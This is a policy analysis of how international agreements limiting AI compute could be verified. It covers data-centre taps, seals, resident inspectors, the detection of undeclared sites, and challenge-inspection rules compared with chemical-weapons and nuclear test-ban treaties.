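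For unclear cases, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests responses of increasing severity. The inspectorate could ask for an explanation, investigate more closely, demand more intrusive checks, require the cluster to pause temporarily, and finally impose partial penalties. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice, but does not say what the procedure should contain. Some cases will probably never be clear, so it would be more realistic to set a limit on the number of unexplained mismatches, above which the operator must accept closer checks even if nobody can prove bad faith.

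The inspectorate's own machines also need a fault limit, because a machine designed to fail selectively can send its owner one bit of secret information each time by failing or not failing.

### Cameras, seals and guards

These records are of little use if someone can unplug the tap. Cankaya does not expect tamper-proof equipment to withstand a capable state in the near future and therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the hardware. They would monitor who enters, which devices people touch, the cables to the taps and the outside of the building. Inspectors would periodically examine seals and a random sample of parts.

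Much of this resembles what the IAEA does between visits to nuclear plants. The agency leaves cameras and seals behind, and some of its instruments send data to headquarters. Cameras and seals should transfer to data centres with little change, since server racks and taps are also meant to stay in place. Remote transmission should transfer too, if the host can confirm that the signal carries only the agreed data. But the agency's radiation detectors measure the nuclear material itself, and nothing equally direct exists for computing. A power meter shows that a chip is working but not what it is computing, so data centres also need taps and replay.

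### Inspectors who live at the site

The 1987 missile treaty offers a model that could start sooner. It allowed up to 30 American inspectors at a time to live beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and as many Soviet inspectors to live beside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The arrangement could last for 13 years. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans needed to check departing vehicles large enough to carry the banned missile. They could do this without roaming the factory.

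Resident inspectors at a data centre could check every chip and drive that enters or leaves, supervise repairs and respond to a broken seal within minutes. But inspectors at the gate would learn nothing about a training run, because its data travel by cable. The tap monitors that traffic, much as the inspectors at Votkinsk checked vehicles leaving by road.

Until taps are ready, people are the main source of information about what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, and having them meet inspectors regularly in person. An engineer who knows that the cluster was training on Tuesday could then contradict a declaration that it was idle. Holding regular meetings with many employees also makes it harder for a government to work out who talked. Resident inspectors could hold these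 meetings every week. A state may still silence all the employees by threatening their families.

In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, took the idea further and proposed inspecting whole laboratories. Inspectors could read code, look at job schedules and question researchers, as well as watch the machines. These inspections could begin as soon as the parties agreed on the people and the rules, while the monitoring equipment for Plan A is one or two years away. Inspections could also expose violations that counting chips would miss, such as preparations for a forbidden run.

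Letting an inspector spend six months in a laboratory exposes its secrets. The isolated computer room is supposed to release only a short verdict, but the inspector leaves with everything he or she remembers. A valuable training method may fit into one sentence, and searching the inspector for USB sticks won't stop it from getting out. The country with the better methods has more to lose, so it will probably resist this access most.

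Inspectors from third countries would reduce the problem only if they kept what they learned secret from both rivals. Plan A avoids much of it by making all AI research public, a far larger concession than letting inspectors in. The parties could also restrict inspectors to job schedules, power records and interviews about declared runs, with no access to the code. That would protect most secrets, but inspectors would again depend on what the operator chose to show them.

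Whole-lab access makes most sense during a short emergency pause, when the parties need assurance within weeks and the laboratories are supposed to have stopped their most sensitive work anyway. For a lasting limit on chips and training runs, it reveals much more than the inspectors need to know. The agreement could require inspectors to leave a laboratory once taps covered its data centres and had withstood an agreed series of test attacks. The host would then have a good reason to help install the taps quickly.

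## Opening a suspected site at short notice

Perfect records from every declared data centre would not reveal one that a state never declared. Syria, for example, declared 26 chemical weapons sites, but after the Assad government fell, the OPCW received information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. To find such sites sooner, inspectors need evidence that points to them and a right to enter quickly.

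### What gives a hidden site away

Satellite images can reveal the largest sites, because 10,000 H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat and need cooling towers or large chillers to remove it. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that such a site would fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small would look unusual. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

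Below that size, a data centre looks more and more like an ordinary building:

| Hidden site | What an observer outside would see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling equipment that is unusual for the size of the building | 3 days | 1 month |
| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket | 1 month | 9 months |
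| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9 months | 8 years |

A state could therefore break the lowest proposed ceiling at a site that satellites would miss. If the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach it, so any site that could break it much sooner should be visible unless the state disguised it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out disguised sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But their 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

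Electricity records have much the same limit, and inspectors can get them only if the host's power companies cooperate. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. A site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as any of millions of mid-sized businesses.

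Sales records show who bought chips even when nobody knows where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. It has located the sites of only 15% of the 20.2 million, though it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips with no known owner and leave roughly a million unexplained. If those were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month, but they would draw about a gigawatt, so a state would more likely spread them over many buildings.

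Each of those buildings would need transformers, chillers and network equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests looking at the records of data centre suppliers too. Those records could expose a site even if its owner bought all its chips before anyone began tracking them.

Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about small sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewarding them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering them and their families asylum. Rewards will help less as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people who could report it.

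This evidence is not proof. A satellite image can show cooling towers but not what they cool, and an informer may be lying, so inspectors have to enter the site.

### From request to entry under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives any member the right to request an inspection of any place in another member state. The accuser should ask for an explanation first where possible, but it doesn't have to wait for the answer. The Executive Council has 12 hours to vote on whether to stop the inspection, and neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the vote.

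The rest of the timetable is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. If the host receives the minimum notice and then uses all the time it can, an inspection of an undeclared site goes like this:

| Hours since the host learned the location | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors land at the point of entry |
| 24 | The host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site |
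| 36 | The host must accept the boundary that the accuser drew around the site, or propose another |
| 48 | The host must have brought the inspectors to the boundary, where they start watching the exits themselves |
| 120 | Any argument about the boundary ends, and the host must let the inspectors in |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Five days gives a host a long time to prepare an undeclared site, which is where it may have the most to hide. Inspectors could enter most declared sites after 39 hours, because the boundary is already settled and the briefing can last no more than three hours.

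For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves. If two people needed half an hour to unplug and load a server, about 100 people working in two shifts could remove 10,000 chips in that time. For the next 24 hours, the host keeps the record. Even after the inspectors take over the record, they are not allowed to search people or private cars on the way out, so an employee could carry out a finished model in a coat pocket.

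The host cannot remove the building, however, and an empty hall with a 10-megawatt power connection and matching cooling would need an explanation. A compute agreement could require states to declare every building equipped to run that many chips, even if it is empty. Inspectors who arrived after the last truck had left would then still find a violation, because the building itself was undeclared.

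### Why nobody has used the right

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and no member has yet requested a challenge inspection. Syria was the obvious case for one, because reports of new chemical attacks appeared in 2014, a year after it joined, and doubts were growing about whether its declaration was complete. Trapp (2019), who spent 13 years in senior posts at the OPCW, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that members seem to have feared the political risks. They may also have worried that a failed inspection would damage the procedure itself.

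In 2013 the Executive Council told the OPCW's staff to inspect any further site that a member linked to Syria's programme, and gave itself no vote to stop such a visit. Removing the vote did not help, because no member used this right either. The Director-General instead negotiated special missions with the Syrian government. These missions could do only what Syria, and later Russia, would support, which left them open to accusations of bias.

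In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France launched airstrikes on three targets in Syria, including the Barzah research centre near Damascus. The OPCW was already inspecting Barzah twice a year and had found nothing wrong on its latest visit. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the three countries should have demanded a challenge inspection instead, and suspects that earlier visits had given Syria too much warning. Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January 2017, postponed it because of security concerns, and let the inspectors into part of the site on 25 February. The delay gave Syria five weeks in which it could have moved things, but doesn't prove that it did.

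Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful protector. In a compute agreement, the likely violators would be great powers themselves. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and said the next step was an OPCW investigation to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

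An unused right to inspect at short notice may still deter some violations, but a government that has watched others hesitate to use it for 29 years will not expect a sudden visit. The parties could require each side to request a few inspections every year, whether or not it had strong suspicions. A request would then no longer be a public accusation, and the inspectors would get practice.

### The test ban's slower procedure

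The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which has still not entered into force, makes inspections harder to start. A request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or from national technical means (a state's own satellites and other intelligence tools), so a whistleblower's report alone would not be enough. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. Abstaining therefore helps the accused state, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it helps the accuser.

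Under a nuclear test ban, the accused state hears about the inspection request within six hours, but the inspectors may take six days to reach the country. The delay does limited harm there because the state can't remove the broken rock and radioactive gas left by an underground explosion, whereas chips are much easier to move.

Under the test ban treaty, states also don't have to accept two inspections at once. The same rule in a compute agreement would let a state with two hidden data centres empty one while inspectors were busy at the other. Test ban inspections can last 60 days, or 130 with an extension, which would be plenty of time. The parties to a compute agreement should allow simultaneous inspections.

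The treaty's clarification procedure, which requires a state to answer questions within 48 hours, is more useful. The Open Nuclear Network (2024) complains that this procedure has had far less attention than on-site inspection, which the treaty's supporters have practised in exercises. Clarification would matter more for AI, because many suspicious buildings will have an innocent explanation. The owner of a paper mill, for example, could resolve suspicions in an hour by walking through the mill with a live camera.

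### What Article X would change

MIRI's draft treaty has a much faster procedure in its Article X, which appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two MIRI researchers. An international agency could inspect a suspected site if it had "credible information" about dangerous AI activities and a majority of its Executive Council agreed. The three procedures compare as follows:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty | Article X |
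|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Three-quarters can stop a visit | 30 of 51 must approve it | A majority must approve it |
| Time for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours | No limit |
| Time to reach the site | Up to 120 hours from notice to entry | Up to six days from the request to arrival in the country | Entry within 24 hours of the agency's call |
| Maximum number of visits | None | One at a time in each country | 20 a year in each country |

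The article doesn't define "credible information", so a Council member could object that any evidence is too weak. The best evidence may come from a spy, and no government will show it to a Council on which the accused has a seat. Article X partly solves this because the agency has its own analysts, who receive secret reports from governments and whistleblowers. They could give the Council their conclusion without revealing the source. A host might feed them false tips to make the agency waste visits and to embarrass it, so they should normally look for a second, unrelated source.

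If the Council that votes on visits had only two members, the United States and China, the accused could block every visit. A larger Council could still delay a visit indefinitely, because it has no deadline and may ask for more information first. During the delay, the accused would know it was under suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rules, which exclude both the accuser and the accused, would solve most of these problems. On a two-member Council those rules would leave nobody to vote, so each country would instead have a right to a certain number of visits.

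Access within 24 hours is five times faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but 100 people could still clear out 10,000 chips in that time. Article X therefore lets officials watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This helps only if the officials arrive in the first hour or two. In a country the size of China or the United States, the agency would need teams in several regions, and it should send one to the exits before it tells the host which site it wants to inspect. The article does not cover the deletion of records, so the parties should add a site freeze that starts when the host is notified.

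The accuser and the accused must both accept the members of the inspection team. The agency keeps lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent arguments over names during the 24 hours. A host could still approve so few inspectors that none is available, so the parties would need to require a minimum number of names, as well as adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on removing names after notice is given.

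With a limit of twenty visits a year, a violator could wait until the agency had used the last one and then have the rest of the year free. The violator could also use up visits by putting large chillers on empty warehouses, or by asking a friendly country to request inspections of harmless sites. The agency could keep a few visits in reserve until December. It could also exclude from the count any visit that exposed a violation, that the host obstructed, or that a friend of the host requested. A majority of the Council can raise the limit, but that again requires a vote when the agency needs to act quickly.

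Article X also forbids deliberate concealment from other countries' satellites. If inspectors found that a state had hidden a data centre's cooling system under a false roof, the roof alone would be a breach.

### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. An unusual pattern would automatically start an inspection, so no government would need to make an accusation. The test ban treaty has a network of 337 monitoring facilities that picks up suspicious tremors, but an inspection still happens only if one government requests it and 30 others approve.

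An automatic trigger would remove the political risk of accusing a powerful country. But the power data would come from the host's grid, and the host might alter it. A state that knew the trigger level could also keep each hidden site just below it. Comparing the grid data with satellite measurements of heat would make altered data easier to detect, and the agency could visit a few randomly chosen buildings below the trigger level. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to set that level. Governments would have to agree on it in advance, and they would probably argue about it as fiercely as they now argue about individual cases.

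Testimony, such as an engineer's report that there are chips in the basement, also cannot set off a trigger of this kind. Scher proposes international search warrants, which could be based on any type of evidence. An international judge, whom the host country had helped to appoint, would read the evidence and decide whether inspectors could search a building, its files and its computers. Scher's paper deals with bans on AI research. Half of the new ideas behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Satellites cannot detect so few chips, but a search could find the researchers' notes.

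A judge can rule on a warrant within hours and in private, so the accused gets no warning from a debate. The host agrees to the judge once, before any dispute, and has no say over later warrants. To keep the host from appointing someone who would never approve a warrant, the parties could choose a panel of judges from third countries and draw one at random for each case.

National law could still delay an inspection or reveal it in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a host country to give access only as far as its constitutional rules on searches allow, and in the United States the owner of a private building could insist on an American warrant. A local judge and police might then learn of the visit before the inspectors arrived. Each country would need a law that let a designated court confirm an international warrant in secret within a few hours.

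Judges and automatic triggers would work well together. A trigger could open a case that no government wanted to open, and a judge could dismiss weak cases before inspectors used up a visit on them.

### When alarms outnumber visits

Most cases for an inspection would be weak if the trigger were even slightly unreliable. Suppose an automatic system monitors 500 sites in one country and wrongly flags 1% of them each month. That makes five false alarms a month, or 60 a year, which is three times the 20 visits that Article X permits. If inspectors followed up every alarm, they would run out of visits by the end of April.

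Inspectors could choose 20 alarms at random instead. If one real violation was hidden among the 60 false alarms, they would have a 33% chance of visiting the right site. Making the system less sensitive would reduce the false alarms to 20 a year, but the system would also miss more real violations.

Inspectors would do better to question a site's owner before using a visit. If owners could explain 80% of the false alarms within 48 hours, with power bills or a live video tour, only 12 a year would remain. Twenty visits would then cover all the remaining alarms in all but about one year in 90. A violator would also try to explain its alarm away, so inspectors should visit a few of the sites whose explanations they had accepted.

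A second source of evidence would also help, as long as its errors had different causes from those of the first. Heat and power use are a poor pair because a smelter looks suspicious on both. Power use and purchases of network equipment would be a better pair, since smelters need little network equipment.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments have argued about such a quota before. Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some tremors would require an on-site inspection. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Mark Daley, a Canadian professor, points out in War on the Rocks that the numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The two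 sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

The example with 60 false alarms shows what an expert could have told them, and what an expert could not:

| Visits a year | Chance of visiting the one real violation among 60 false alarms | The same, once questions have reduced the false alarms to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 11% | 54% |
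| 20 | 33% | 100% |

Seven visits are clearly better than three, but no one can calculate whether a 54% chance is enough. The table suggests that negotiators should spend less time on the quota and more on the questions that come before a visit, because seven visits with good questions would be more effective than 20 without them.

Opponents of an agreement can exploit this uncertainty. During the test ban debates, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, and opponents assumed the worst. Daley expects critics of compute limits to do the same, treating every conceivable way to cheat as proof that inspection cannot work. He wants independent experts to test these methods first, so that the parties argue about measured risks.

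### Keeping spies out of the inspection team

The Soviet Union had reason to offer so few visits, because another government could request one mainly to spy. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. Companies have similar worries. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

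Belfield proposes inspecting only the largest clusters. That is sensible for routine visits, but it would defeat the purpose of a challenge inspection, because the sites that satellites miss are small.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has other safeguards. It keeps the accuser's citizens off the inspection team and lets the accuser send an observer only if the host agrees. Inspectors may collect only what bears on the accusation and must discard anything else. Afterwards, the Executive Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and it can consider making the accuser pay for the visit. A compute agreement should limit that penalty to requests made in bad faith, because having to pay whenever a suspicion turned out to be wrong would give governments another reason not to request inspections.

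Military bases are the hardest case. Scher and Thiergart want states to keep AI data centres out of them, but a state building a secret one would ignore this rule, and would find a base useful because it could give a plausible reason to refuse entry. The parties therefore can't exempt bases from inspection. Inspectors could begin by measuring the power entering the base and the heat leaving it. If those readings were inconclusive, two inspectors from a third country could enter to see only one building.

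The host will also want proof of what the inspectors took away. Daley suggests designing inspections so that the host can check what information inspectors collected, kept and passed on. In a challenge inspection, the host could supply cameras from a stock that both sides have tested, and get a copy of every photograph before the team leaves.
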